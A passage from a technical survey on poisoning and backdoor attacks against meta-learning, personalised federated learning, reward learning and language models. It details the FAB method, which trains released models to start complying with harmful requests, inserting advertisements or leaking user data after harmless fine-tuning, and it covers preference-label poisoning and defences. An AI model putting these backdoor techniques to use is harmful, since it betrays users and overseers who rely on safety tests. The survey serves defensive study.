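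The defence reduced the attack's success rate to about 20%, which is chance level, on Omniglot and mini-ImageNet. Omniglot accuracy stayed above 96%, but mini-ImageNet accuracy on new classes fell to about 35%, compared with about 50% for the same poisoned model after ordinary adaptation. On CelebA, the defence only reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to about 50%, and it lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

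Much of the benefit seems to come from the random weights. When Chen and colleagues diluted the model the same way but fine-tuned it normally, without a matching network, the results on Omniglot were mostly as good. On mini-ImageNet the attack success rate fell to 30%, and on CelebA to between 20% and 30%, lower than with the full defence, though accuracy also fell further. When they kept 60% of the shared weights instead of 30%, the full defence failed on Omniglot, and on CelebA the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. This supports the view that the backdoor persists because the starting weights persist. It also means the user has to discard much of what the group learned together, without knowing in advance how much is enough.

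The server can do better if it is allowed to see each participant's update. For each weight, it can take the median of the proposed changes instead of the average. If three participants propose changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 9, the average is 3.1 but the median is 0.2, so the attacker's enlarged update has almost no effect. In the extended experiments, this blocked the attack with only a minor loss of accuracy. However, updates can reveal the private data behind them, so many federated systems use encryption that lets the server see only their sum. The median can't be used with that encryption, although the user-side defence still works. An attacker could also send a less conspicuous update.

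### Later attacks on personalised models

Later research has mostly studied personalised federated learning, a broader family of methods in which participants train a shared model and then each adapt it to their own data. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, tested ten such methods, including Per-FedAvg, which builds MAML into the shared training. They found that personalisation often protects against older backdoor attacks, because fine-tuning on clean data makes the model stop responding to the trigger. Chen and colleagues found otherwise. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in personalised systems usually work on the same set of classes, so their own data is more likely to include correct examples of whichever class the attacker affects.

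Lyu and colleagues then built an attack that survives personalisation. It adjusts the trigger until learning the backdoor requires nearly the same weight changes as learning the real task, so clean fine-tuning no longer pulls the model away from the backdoor. The attack succeeded against all ten methods and got past six defences, including one similar to the median that drops the largest and smallest proposed changes before averaging the rest.

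Another result weakens the case for replacing only the final layer. In some personalised systems, participants share the layers that extract features and keep their classification layers private. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that poisons only the shared layers. It succeeded 94% of the time on handwritten digits, 81% on pictures of clothing and 59% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A matching network also relies on shared feature layers, which may be why the random dilution matters so much. However, this attack was not tested on a matching network.

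In *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controlled ten of 100 participants, and each participant kept private copies of the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. A trigger spread across the whole image worked at least 96% of the time on four datasets. BadNet, an older and simpler attack, worked between 92% and 98% of the time, so this form of personalisation already offered little protection. The new trigger's main advantage was being harder to remove. After a standard backdoor-removal procedure, it still worked 90% of the time on one network, compared with 59% for BadNet.

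### Spoiling a starting policy through its rewards

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can corrupt meta-training through the rewards. MAML here trains a starting policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. The agent adapts this policy using the rewards from one set of trials. It then runs a second set with the adapted policy and uses those rewards to improve the starting policy.

Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, placed an attacker between the agent and its simulator. The attacker multiplies the rewards by a number δ, where δ = 1 would leave them unchanged. In the basic version, it alters only the rewards used for adaptation. Write J(θ) for the expected total reward of policy θ on a task. The attacker and the learner then pull in opposite directions on the same quantity:

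minimise over δ, maximise over θ: the average, across tasks, of J(θ + α δ ∇J(θ))

With δ fixed at 1, this is the ordinary MAML objective with reward in place of loss. A negative δ reverses the adaptation step, so meta-training optimizes the starting policy to do well after a step in the wrong direction. When the agent later adapts with honest rewards, it moves in the opposite direction.

The attacker ultimately wants the agent to perform poorly in that later, honest setting, but cannot observe that performance during training. Li and colleagues proved that, if the gradients are bounded, the agent's performance in the honest setting can exceed its training performance under attack by at most a constant times |δ − 1|. An attacker who lowers training performance while keeping δ near 1 therefore also limits how well the agent can do later.

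The experiments included an intermittent attacker, which waits for training to settle before each change to δ, and a persistent one, which changes δ at every iteration. The table shows average total reward after one adaptation step with honest rewards. All the rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. In the navigation task, an agent moves to a goal on a plane. In the other task, a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" must run at a given speed.

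| Task and rewards altered | No attack | Intermittent | Persistent | Persistent, smaller learner step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, adaptation only | −10.9 | −30.1 | −298.8 | −11.5 |
| Navigation, both sets of trials | −10.9 | −155.8 | −489.0 | −11.3 |
| Half-cheetah, adaptation only | −63.4 | −129.3 | −101.1 | −63.3 |
| Half-cheetah, both sets of trials | −63.4 | −98.9 | −93.7 | Unsuccessful |

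In one navigation run, the agent searched the corner opposite the goal. The learner's training curve sometimes rose while the policy's real performance got worse.

Some of the half-cheetah results are hard to explain. The persistent attack on adaptation ended with δ at 0.98, which is equivalent to shortening the adaptation step by 2%. A change that small should do little harm, so some of the damage may have come from how δ varied during training, or from training that was already unstable.

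The last column of the table shows the results of an attempted defence, in which Li and colleagues cut the step size for the learner's updates to its starting policy from 0.1 to 0.01. This is meant to let the attacker settle on its most damaging δ first, so that the learner can find the best policy against it. With one adaptation step, the defence restored nearly all the lost reward in three of the four cases. But Li and colleagues also raised the attacker's step size from 0.01 to 0.1, which a real defender couldn't do, so the experiment does not show how much the smaller learner step achieves alone. With two adaptation steps, the defended navigation agent scored −33.7 when the attacker altered only the adaptation rewards, compared with −6.4 without an attack. Li and colleagues call the method largely a heuristic.

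Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, moved the attack to the adaptation stage. Their agent is a transformer that learns a new task in context, from its own past actions and rewards. In a simple task with five options, an attacker who could alter the reward at 40% of the steps raised the agent's regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, from 11.5 to 59.4. Training the agent against simulated attackers lowered its regret under attack to 24.2 but slightly raised its regret without an attack, to 13.0. When the same trained agent faced an attacker that adjusted to the agent's behaviour, its regret rose to 88.1. Training against that kind of attacker lowered this to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack to 21.3.

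## A released model that turns harmful when its user fine-tunes it

An attacker who publishes a finished model controls every weight, rather than sharing control of the starting weights with honest participants as in a federated group. But other people can test the published model before they use it. An ordinary backdoor is active on release, so anyone who finds the trigger by chance will expose it. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Watch Your Steps* by making fine-tuning itself the trigger.

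The FAB method (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors) produces a language model that behaves well and passes safety tests, but begins to misbehave when a user fine-tunes it on harmless data, such as maths problems. Unlike the backdoors in federated meta-learning, which survived adaptation, this behaviour appears only after adaptation. The attacker doesn't need to know which data the user will choose, or do anything more after publishing the model.

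### A loss with three parts

MAML searches for starting weights that work well after adaptation. FAB uses the same two-level training to find weights that work well before fine-tuning and misbehave in a chosen way after it. Write θ for the weights the attacker will publish and ft(θ) for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. The attacker minimises:

λ₁ × D(θ) + λ₂ × H(ft(θ)) + λ₃ × H(θ + noise)

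D measures how far the model's answers differ from those of a well-behaved reference model. H is low when the model answers as the attacker wants, for example by complying with harmful requests. The three λs weight the parts.

The first part makes the model look normal at release. Gloaguen and colleagues wanted one model to refuse ordinary requests only after fine-tuning, but when they gave this part too little importance, the model refused 96% of them before any fine-tuning. When they gave it too much, the model barely learned the hidden behaviour.

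The second part makes the model misbehave after fine-tuning. For each update, the attacker copies the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on ordinary data and measures H on the fine-tuned copy. MAML would then work back through every fine-tuning step to calculate how θ affected the result. FAB instead finds the change that would make the copy misbehave more and applies it directly to θ. This shortcut, which Finn and colleagues had already tried, saves a great deal of computation by treating fine-tuning as if it added a fixed amount to each weight.

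The third part is meant to handle users whose fine-tuning differs from what the attacker rehearsed. The attacker adds random noise to the weights, to stand in for changes they can't predict, and trains the noisy model to misbehave too. One test tried to make a model with 1 billion parameters (weights) mention a fast-food chain in its answers. With rehearsal alone, the model did so in 12% of answers after medical fine-tuning and 15% after maths fine-tuning. Adding noise raised these figures to 40% and 30%. With noise but no rehearsal, the figure was only 0.2%.

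In a simplified picture, the published weights sit inside a small region of good behaviour surrounded by bad behaviour, and fine-tuning moves them out of it. This picture helps explain which kinds of fine-tuning trigger the harmful behaviour and how a user can test for the attack.

### Refusals that disappear after harmless training

The most serious case concerns Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The attack aimed to remove those refusals. Another language model judged whether answers to harmful requests violated the provider's policies, and the table gives the percentage that did for the untouched model and the attacked one.

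| User's fine-tuning data | Untouched model | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| Medical questions | 22.5 | 92.1 |
| Mathematics | 24.2 | 94.7 |
| Programming | 42.7 | 89.9 |

At release, the attacked model looked slightly safer than the original. Harmless fine-tuning also weakens the original model's refusals, so the attack's effect is the difference between the columns, 45 to 71 percentage points after fine-tuning. On the 1-billion-parameter version, harmful compliance rose from 14.2% to between 51.5% and 93.0%.

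The attack made the larger model less capable. Its score fell from 56.7% to 42.7% on a programming benchmark and from 68.5% to 56.4% on school maths. A user who compared it closely with the original might wonder why it was worse. But the attacker can also give people a reason to download it. Gloaguen and colleagues made a version that was better than the original at Galician, a language most models handle poorly, with 48% accuracy instead of 42%. After medical fine-tuning, 92% of this version's answers contained the advertising phrase.

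They also tested the advertising attack on two other small models. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of answers contained the phrase. Afterwards, between 11% and 65% did, depending on the model and the data, except that fine-tuning on general instructions kept the rate below 1%. That data teaches the model to give ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which counteracts the planted behaviour. Making a model refuse harmless requests was harder, because most fine-tuning data rewards answering. After maths training, the two models refused 25% and 22% of these requests, compared with 3% and 6% for untouched models. Training on the other data raised the refusal rate little or not at all.

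### How much variation the attack tolerates

Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements support a weaker claim than their statement that FAB "works in most realistic finetuning configurations". Using the 1-billion-parameter advertising model, they changed one of the user's choices at a time and averaged five runs of each. The table shows the percentage of answers containing the phrase. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

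| User's choice | Medical | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Gradual start, then linear decline in learning rate | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Gradual start, then curved decline in learning rate | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Double the learning rate | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| One fifth of the learning rate | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
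| One tenth of the learning rate | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| SGD optimizer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In six of the nine variations, the rate stays below 9% on every dataset. The failure with LoRA matters most in practice because many people use it to save memory. The attack may fail at small learning rates because the weights don't move far enough, and at a large one because training overwrites the planted behaviour. The attack did carry over to some other kinds of training. The phrase appeared in 7% to 17% of answers when the user trained the model to copy another model's output probabilities, and in 12% when the user trained it on people's preferences between answers.

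A rate of 3% is still far above that of an untouched model, which almost never produces the phrase. The test also covers only the advertising attack. The jailbreak attack had much larger effects in the main test, so it might tolerate more variation, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the jailbreak models.

They argue that this sensitivity matters less to an attacker than to a defender. Suppose the harmful behaviour activates for only one user in twenty. If a thousand people fine-tune the model, the attacker still gets about fifty harmful models with no extra work. A developer who wants a released model to keep its refusals, perhaps by using the same kind of simulated fine-tuning as a defence, has a much harder task. If the safeguard withstands 19 out of 20 fine-tuning methods, someone who wants to break it can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent one-in-twenty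 chance of success, the chance that at least one has worked passes 50% on the fourteenth attempt.

### Larger models and models that act

Gloaguen and colleagues attacked only models of up to 3 billion parameters, because simulating fine-tuning at every step takes a lot of computation. In October 2026, Lee, Patil and colleagues repeated the jailbreak attack on three chat models of 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters (*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*). At release, the models gave harmful answers to at most 3% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, they did so 92.5%, 61.5% and 82.5% of the time. The same training raised the rate for an unattacked copy of the 4-billion-parameter model only from 0.5% to 9.5%. Fine-tuning the attacked copy again on medical questions and then on programming raised its rate further, to 73.0%.

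The tests on these chat models used the same optimizer and learning rate as FAB's main test. They extend the attack to larger models, but they don't show that it works under a wider range of user choices.

Lee and colleagues also adapted FAB to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools or operating a screen. For each situation, the attacker specifies a safe action for the released agent to take and a harmful one to take after fine-tuning, such as sending the user's private information to a stranger. They planted three kinds of harm in each agent. Two tool-using agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, acted harmfully in about 1% of test cases before harmless fine-tuning and in more than 97% after it. For two screen-using agents, the rate rose from about 10% to 82% in one and 88% in the other.

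The harm also spread beyond what the attacker had trained. On separate attacks involving other tools, the tool-using agents took harmful actions 26% to 27% of the time at release and 83% to 89% after fine-tuning. The comparison with an untouched model covers only the 4-billion-parameter chat model, so it isn't clear how much of this increase harmless fine-tuning would have caused by itself.

### Deferred backdoors in image models

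Before FAB, researchers had found other ways to delay a backdoor. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes an attack on an image network that other people will adapt to their own classes. The attacker picks a class that the network does not yet recognise, such as a particular person's face, and trains the network's inner layers to represent a trigger the same way as that class. The attacker then removes the class from the final layer. The backdoor stays incomplete until a user adds the missing class, when ordinary training connects the trigger to it. The attack relies on the user leaving the inner layers mostly unchanged.

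Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, planted a complete backdoor and then hid it. They trained the network to ignore the trigger but changed only some of its layers, so the rest still carried the backdoor and further training could easily undo the concealment. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time at release. After fine-tuning on clean data, it worked between 49% and 94% of the time, depending on the network and the type of trigger. The attack was less reliable when users retrained more of the network, and in some such cases the success rate fell below 10%.

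Two attacks simulate the user's fine-tuning, as FAB does, but also design the trigger to suit it. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimises the trigger and the model together on substitute data. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision encoders, the networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. It fine-tunes several copies of the encoder and searches for a faint pattern that works as a trigger on all of them. It then trains the encoder on the user's likely task and the backdoor together, and finally trains it to ignore the pattern until someone fine-tunes the encoder again.

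In one test, the attacker wanted a satellite image classifier to label any image with the pattern as a parking lot. The pattern worked on 0.01% of images at release and 87% after the user fine-tuned the whole network. The 0.01% figure overstates how well the attacker had suppressed the backdoor, because the released network could not yet classify satellite images better than chance. The increase still shows that clean training can restore a suppressed backdoor.

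Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor survived fine-tuning better when the network learned the genuine task well while they were planting the backdoor. They suggest that the backdoor then uses the same features as the task, so the user's training is less likely to change them. Lyu and colleagues relied on a similar overlap in their attack on personalised models. Relying on this overlap also limits the attack, because the attacker has to guess the user's task in advance. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers changed 45% of answers when the user fine-tuned the network on similar photographs, but only 0.04% when the user chose handwritten digits instead.

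With LoRA, the pattern still worked 55% of the time, though this was a single run on one small network. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also applied FAB to the satellite images. FAB's backdoor worked 97% of the time before fine-tuning and only 22% afterward, so it was neither hidden nor durable. But they had to adapt FAB to images themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works on language models.

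### Checks before and after fine-tuning

A user's most direct protection is to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a user can run the tests early and stop training if the model fails. Testing only the new skill is not enough, because a model can improve at maths while it stops refusing harmful requests.

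Fine-tuning makes even a model nobody has tampered with comply with more harmful requests, so the best comparison is an untampered copy of the same model, fine-tuned in the same way. The test must also cover the behaviour the attacker chose, because a standard set of harmful requests would not reveal a model that inserts advertisements. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a model that was harder to detect because it needed both fine-tuning and a keyword in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it produced the advertising phrase in 40% to 68% of answers when the keyword was present and in at most 0.4% when it was absent. A tester who did not know the keyword would probably conclude that the model was clean.

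Users can also probe a model before they spend time and money on training it. If the good behaviour occupies only a small region, any sufficiently large change to the weights should expose the attack. Gloaguen and colleagues tried two such changes on the 1-billion-parameter advertising model:

- Small random noise in the weights had almost no effect, with the phrase in 0.6% of answers. Noise four times as large raised the rate to 99.1%.
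- Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, had no effect at 8 bits, where the rate was 0.4%. At 4 bits, it was 91.8%.

These probes still worked when the attacker trained without noise. The same large noise produced the phrase in 94.5% of answers, and 4-bit quantization produced it in 55.5%. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) also uses random weight changes, but to expose abilities that a model hides during tests.

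Gloaguen and colleagues tested the probes on just one small model with one easily recognised behaviour. If a model stopped refusing harmful requests, the result would be harder to interpret, because heavy noise may also damage the safety training of a model that nobody has tampered with. A user would again need a trusted model for comparison. An attacker who expects a particular probe could also try to train the model to pass it.

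Quantization can also trigger harmful behavior. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision but less than 3% of the time after quantization. Quantization rounds weights, so many weights map to the same stored value. If a system rounds to whole numbers, for example, 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3. The attacker starts with a harmful model and adjusts its weights until it behaves well, but keeps each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends this type of attack to agents. Users should therefore test the exact version they intend to run, after both fine-tuning and quantization.

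Scanners designed to find ordinary backdoors offer limited help. Jin and colleagues ran two such scanners on five of their released networks, and neither flagged any of them. Removing neurons that were inactive on clean images before fine-tuning lowered the backdoor's later success rate only from 87% to 60%. A newer tool, CLIP-Inspector, identified all five attacked CLIP models and reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, with accuracy still at 95%, but it works only on that family of models. A survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, similarly found that language-model defences designed for one stage (before, during or after fine-tuning) rarely worked against attacks from another.

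### Using the model's good behaviour against the attacker

Lee and colleagues developed a defence that works during fine-tuning and needs no trusted copy of the model. Because the attacker has to make the released model behave safely, the defence can use that behaviour as a reference. Before training, the user gives the model some harmful requests and saves its responses, which are mostly refusals. The model also rewrites each request into a harmless one on the same subject.

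At each training step, the defence previews the next weight change and measures its effect on the saved responses. It adds a penalty if the change would make a refusal less likely on the harmful request or more likely on the harmless version. A higher loss means a less likely response. Suppose a saved refusal has a loss of 0.2 on its harmful request at release. If the previewed change would raise the loss to 0.5, the penalty is proportional to the increase of 0.3. If the change would lower the loss to 0.1, the defence adds no penalty.

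This reduced the three attacked chat models' rate of harmful answers to 1–2%. The models refused 2–8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A simpler defence, which mixed the saved refusals into the training data, also stopped the harmful answers but made the 4-billion-parameter model refuse 44% of those harmless requests. With the preview, accuracy on school maths stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

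The defence can also help with a model that is already harmful at release. If such a model rarely refuses, the user asks it to write refusals and saves those. A 4-billion-parameter chat model with an ordinary backdoor gave harmful answers to 61.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and to none after fine-tuning with the defence. On the separate set of attacks involving other tools, the smaller tool-using agent's rate of harmful actions fell from 27% at release to 7%, but the larger agent's stayed at 26%.

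The defence works less well if the saved responses are harmful. When Lee and colleagues replaced half of the saved responses for a screen-using agent with harmful ones, the agent's rate of harmful actions after fine-tuning rose from 6% to 49%. The user also has to supply harmful requests that cover the relevant risks. For example, a collection of dangerous questions might do nothing to stop a model from inserting advertisements into its answers to ordinary questions.

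## Corrupting goals and preferences learned from a few examples

Some few-shot systems learn a reward function or a model of one person's preferences from their examples, which gives an attacker an explicit goal to change. There seems to be no published attack on the starting weights of such a system, or on a reward model personalised to one user. However, researchers have attacked similar systems, including agents that learn from rewards in context and language-model policies trained on human comparisons.

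### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The system has to infer an expert's goals from demonstrations of what the expert did. Xu and colleagues, who applied MAML to reward functions, assume that experts are sensible but imperfect. In their model, the probability that an expert takes a given path is proportional to e raised to the total reward along it, so a path worth 3 is about 2.7 times as likely as a path worth 2. To fit the reward function, the system compares where the expert went with where an agent pursuing the current reward would go. If the expert walks on dirt more often than that agent would, the system raises the reward for dirt. Each inner step of MAML makes this kind of correction.

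In one set of tests, an agent in a simulated house had to go somewhere or carry an object from one place to another. After meta-training on 1,004 tasks, the system received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often (%) an agent that pursued the inferred reward succeeded in houses it had not seen in training.

| Starting weights | Going somewhere | Carrying an object | All tasks |
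|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.9 | 48.1 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary pretraining on the earlier tasks | 89.7 | 38.3 | 73.3 |
| Meta-trained | 91.0 | 56.3 | 82.6 |
| Meta-trained, before any demonstrations | 34.6 | 4.3 | 25.3 |

The system learns most of the goal from the demonstrations, since the meta-trained weights achieve little without them, but the starting weights also matter. On the carrying tasks, five demonstrations led to success rates of 38%, 48% or 56%, depending on the starting weights, and ordinary pretraining was worse than no pretraining. All of these weights came from honest data, so a poor starting point can distort the inferred goal even when nobody intends it to. In a second environment, seen from above, training from random weights caught up with the meta-trained weights at about 20 demonstrations, so the starting point matters most to users who provide few examples.

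### Learning from comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two clips of a robot looks better than to demonstrate a task. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used MAML to train a reward model that adapts to a new task from such comparisons. The model adds up the reward r over each clip, and its loss on one comparison is:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred clip) − r(rejected clip)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

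This is the Bradley–Terry model from the travel-booking example, written as a loss. Suppose the reward model scores one clip ln 4 higher than the other, so it predicts an 80% chance that the user prefers it. If the user agrees, the loss is 0.22 and its slope with respect to the reward gap has magnitude 0.2. If an attacker reverses the label, the loss is 1.61 and the slope has magnitude 0.8. The hostile label therefore has four times as much effect on the next gradient step as the honest one, whereas the two would have cancelled out in the booking system. Gradient descent responds most to labels that contradict the model's predictions, as hostile labels usually do.

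Hejna and Sadigh trained the starting weights on comparisons from ten earlier robot tasks, such as opening doors. On new tasks, the system generally performed as well as PEBBLE, an earlier method without this pretraining, while using a twentieth as many comparisons. PEBBLE had needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer.

Hejna and Sadigh did not study attacks, but two features of their design would matter to an attacker. The system trains several reward models and asks the user mainly about pairs on which the models' predictions differ, so anyone who answered in the user's place would receive the questions whose answers change the reward most. After each round of feedback, the system resets the reward models to their pretrained weights and adapts them again to all the comparisons so far. If the user finds and deletes a hostile comparison, its effect disappears at the next reset,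 but corrupted starting weights would come back at every reset, no matter how much feedback the user had given.

In one of Hejna and Sadigh's tests, an uncorrupted prior hindered learning. A robot arm can close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made progress on this task with human feedback. The pretrained reward model instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, as earlier tasks had required. They cite this as a case where pretraining constrained the reward too much.

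### Treating each user as a task

Developers usually train chat models on comparisons pooled from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model with the loss above and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats the following quantity as the reward for an answer and puts it into the same loss:

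reward = β × log(probability under the model being trained / probability under a reference model)

The reference model is usually the one that training started from, and β sets how strongly training holds the new model to it.

Pooling users' comparisons averages out their differences. FSPO, Singh and colleagues' personalisation method, puts a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt, so the same weights produce a different implicit reward for each person. During training, the model reads some of a user's comparisons and learns to predict the others. The best version of FSPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which trains the model toward a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers.

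With N comparisons, the labels can distinguish at most 2^N users, or 256 for eight comparisons. Everything else the model assumes about a user must come from its weights. Singh and colleagues trained the weights on synthetic preferences, which they produced by asking language models to choose between answers on behalf of invented people. On general questions from 1,500 synthetic users, a language-model judge preferred FSPO's answers to an unpersonalised model's 82.6% of the time. The figure was 72.4% for a model trained on pooled comparisons and 67.3% for VPL, an earlier method that explicitly models how reward functions vary between users. In a test with 50 real people, participants preferred FSPO's answers to the unpersonalised model's 68% of the time.

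The synthetic users are unusually consistent. Singh and colleagues added details to each description until the labelling model could choose reliably, which cut the average uncertainty of its choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a unit of information). If every pair were equally uncertain, the labelling model would have chosen the less likely answer about 34% of the time before the details were added and about 3% afterward. A model trained on users who almost never contradict themselves has little basis for discounting a label. By the same reasoning as in the booking system example, this should give each hostile label more influence, but nobody seems to have tested FSPO with altered labels.

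In a further version, the model first writes a description of the user from the comparisons and then uses it to answer. This raised the win rate to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% for a model given the true description. The description might also help a user notice tampering, because "prefers expensive hotels" is easier to check than eight separate choices. This would work only if the description still matched what drove the answers after an attack.

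### Altering rewards while an agent learns

Sasnauskas and colleagues ran the closest experiment to an attack on fast goal learning, using an agent that learns from rewards in context. Their study is new in altering rewards while a trained agent adapts. They describe it as the first study of reward poisoning in meta-reinforcement learning, but Li, Lei and Zhu had already altered rewards during meta-training.

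The attacker sees the true rewards and can change what the agent receives at up to 40% of steps by adding a fixed amount for each option. Suppose one option has an average reward of 0.9 and another has 0.6. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the better option's reward 40% of the time, its average appears to be only 0.5, and an agent that learns perfectly from its rewards will settle on the other option. The attacker finds effective amounts by trial and error over many episodes and does not need the agent's weights. The limit on these amounts is generous, since the square root of the sum of their squares can reach 3 when the options' average rewards lie between 0 and 1.

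The table compares the agent's regret, or lost reward, with that of Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method, and trimmed-mean UCB, which is designed to resist corrupted rewards.

| Learner | No attack | Random changes | Attack trained on this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| In-context agent | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
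| In-context agent, adversarially trained | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

In the adversarial training behind the last row, the agent saw altered rewards but learned to name the truly best option. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the agent learns what tasks and attacks usually look like, and so can discount implausible rewards. This would explain why it handles random changes no better than the undefended agent does, and why it does worse against them than against a trained attack. This training also requires knowing the best option in each task. When 30% of these answers named the second-best option, regret under attack rose to 41.2.

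In a small grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, the attack reduced the undefended agent's average reward from 307 to 144. The defended agent earned 242 under attack, but only 267 without one, compared with the undefended agent's 307. Both experiments measure how much true reward the agent loses, and they show that corrupted feedback can turn an agent away from its real goal. They don't test whether an attacker can choose the new goal, because the attacker did not try to make the agent pursue a particular one.

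### How many comparisons an attacker must add

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who chooses comparisons to add to a training set so that the trained system ends up close to a particular policy. They assume a powerful attacker, who knows the existing data, the reference policy and the training method, and can write a pair of answers that differ in any desired way. They also assume simple models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

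The simplest case has no honest comparisons. The attacker wants the reward weights w and adds n identical comparisons that favour them, while a penalty of strength λ pulls the weights towards zero. Let x be the difference in reward between the two answers under w. Training settles on w when the two forces balance:

λ‖w‖² = n × x / (1 + eˣ)

The fraction on the right is the influence of one comparison. It is small when x is small, because the answers barely differ, and when x is large, because the model already gives the label a high probability. It peaks at 0.278, when x is about 1.28, so in this model, as in the booking system, a single comparison has limited influence. The attacker therefore needs λ‖w‖²/0.278 comparisons, rounded up, or 18 if λ‖w‖² is 5.

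Nika and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many hostile comparisons an attacker needs when the training set also contains honest ones. For single choices between answers, each honest comparison adds at most 2‖w‖/0.278 hostile ones, or about seven if w has length 1. This is a worst case, and an attacker whose goal already fits the honest data may need none. But the limit grows in proportion to the honest data, so corrupting a system that adapts from eight comparisons may take far fewer hostile ones than corrupting a system trained on 80,000.

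For DPO, the number of comparisons an attacker needs also has a lower limit, which depends on the distance d between the weights of the reference policy and those of the attacker's target. With no honest data and a negligible margin for error, the attacker needs about λd²/0.278 comparisons, rounded up to an even number, or 58 when λ = 1 and d = 4. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison than RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy.

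This protection depends on a trustworthy reference policy. If an attacker had already moved it halfway to the target, d would be 2 and the number would fall from 58 to 16. Nika and colleagues did not study an attacker who corrupts both the starting weights and the examples, but their formula implies that tampering with the weights can greatly reduce the number of hostile examples needed. The lower limit also falls by one for each honest comparison in the data, so it may provide no protection for a large dataset.

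### Flipping labels that are already there

An attacker who cannot add comparisons may still be able to reverse the labels on existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses this attack on DPO, again for simple models with fixed features.

Their main result is that each flip has a fixed effect. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, and p the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The comparison contributes −β(1 − p)v to the gradient. After a flip, it contributes βpv. The difference is always βv, whatever p is:

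| p | Before the flip | After the flip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.4 βv | 0.6 βv | βv |
| 0.9 | −0.1 βv | 0.9 βv | βv |

The attacker can therefore calculate every flip's effect before training begins. The attacker then has to choose a set of flips whose combined effect cancels the clean data's gradient at the target policy. This requires full knowledge of the comparisons, the features, the reference policy and β.

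A defender can use the same calculation to show when an attack is impossible. Each flip can cover at most 2β of the gap. If β is 0.1 and the gap has length 1.4, the attacker needs at least seven flips, and seven are enough only if their effects all point directly along the gap. If the comparisons' effects are all at right angles to each other, the combined effect of K flips grows only with the square root of K, and the attacker needs at least 49. A varied set of comparisons is therefore harder to exploit than a repetitive one.

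Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on data from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of comparisons between answers to real questions. With 50 comparisons, both methods found exactly the seven label flips that led to the target policy, one in about 0.7 seconds and the other in about 0.1 milliseconds. The policy trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target policy.

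However, the researchers had chosen the target by first picking seven comparisons to flip, so they knew that a solution existed. Finding out whether flips can reach an arbitrary target is computationally hard in general, and often they can't. With eight comparisons, for example, an attacker who can only flip labels can produce just 256 label patterns. An attacker who can write new comparisons has far more freedom. In a neural network whose features change during training, the effect of a flip also depends on the current weights, so the attacker can't calculate it once in advance.

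### Mistaken users and hostile outsiders

People often mislabel comparisons even when there is no attacker. Hejna and Sadigh found that the two options in the most informative pairs often looked identical to the people judging them. They let users skip hard questions and asked more questions chosen at random, but some answers still disagreed with the true goal.

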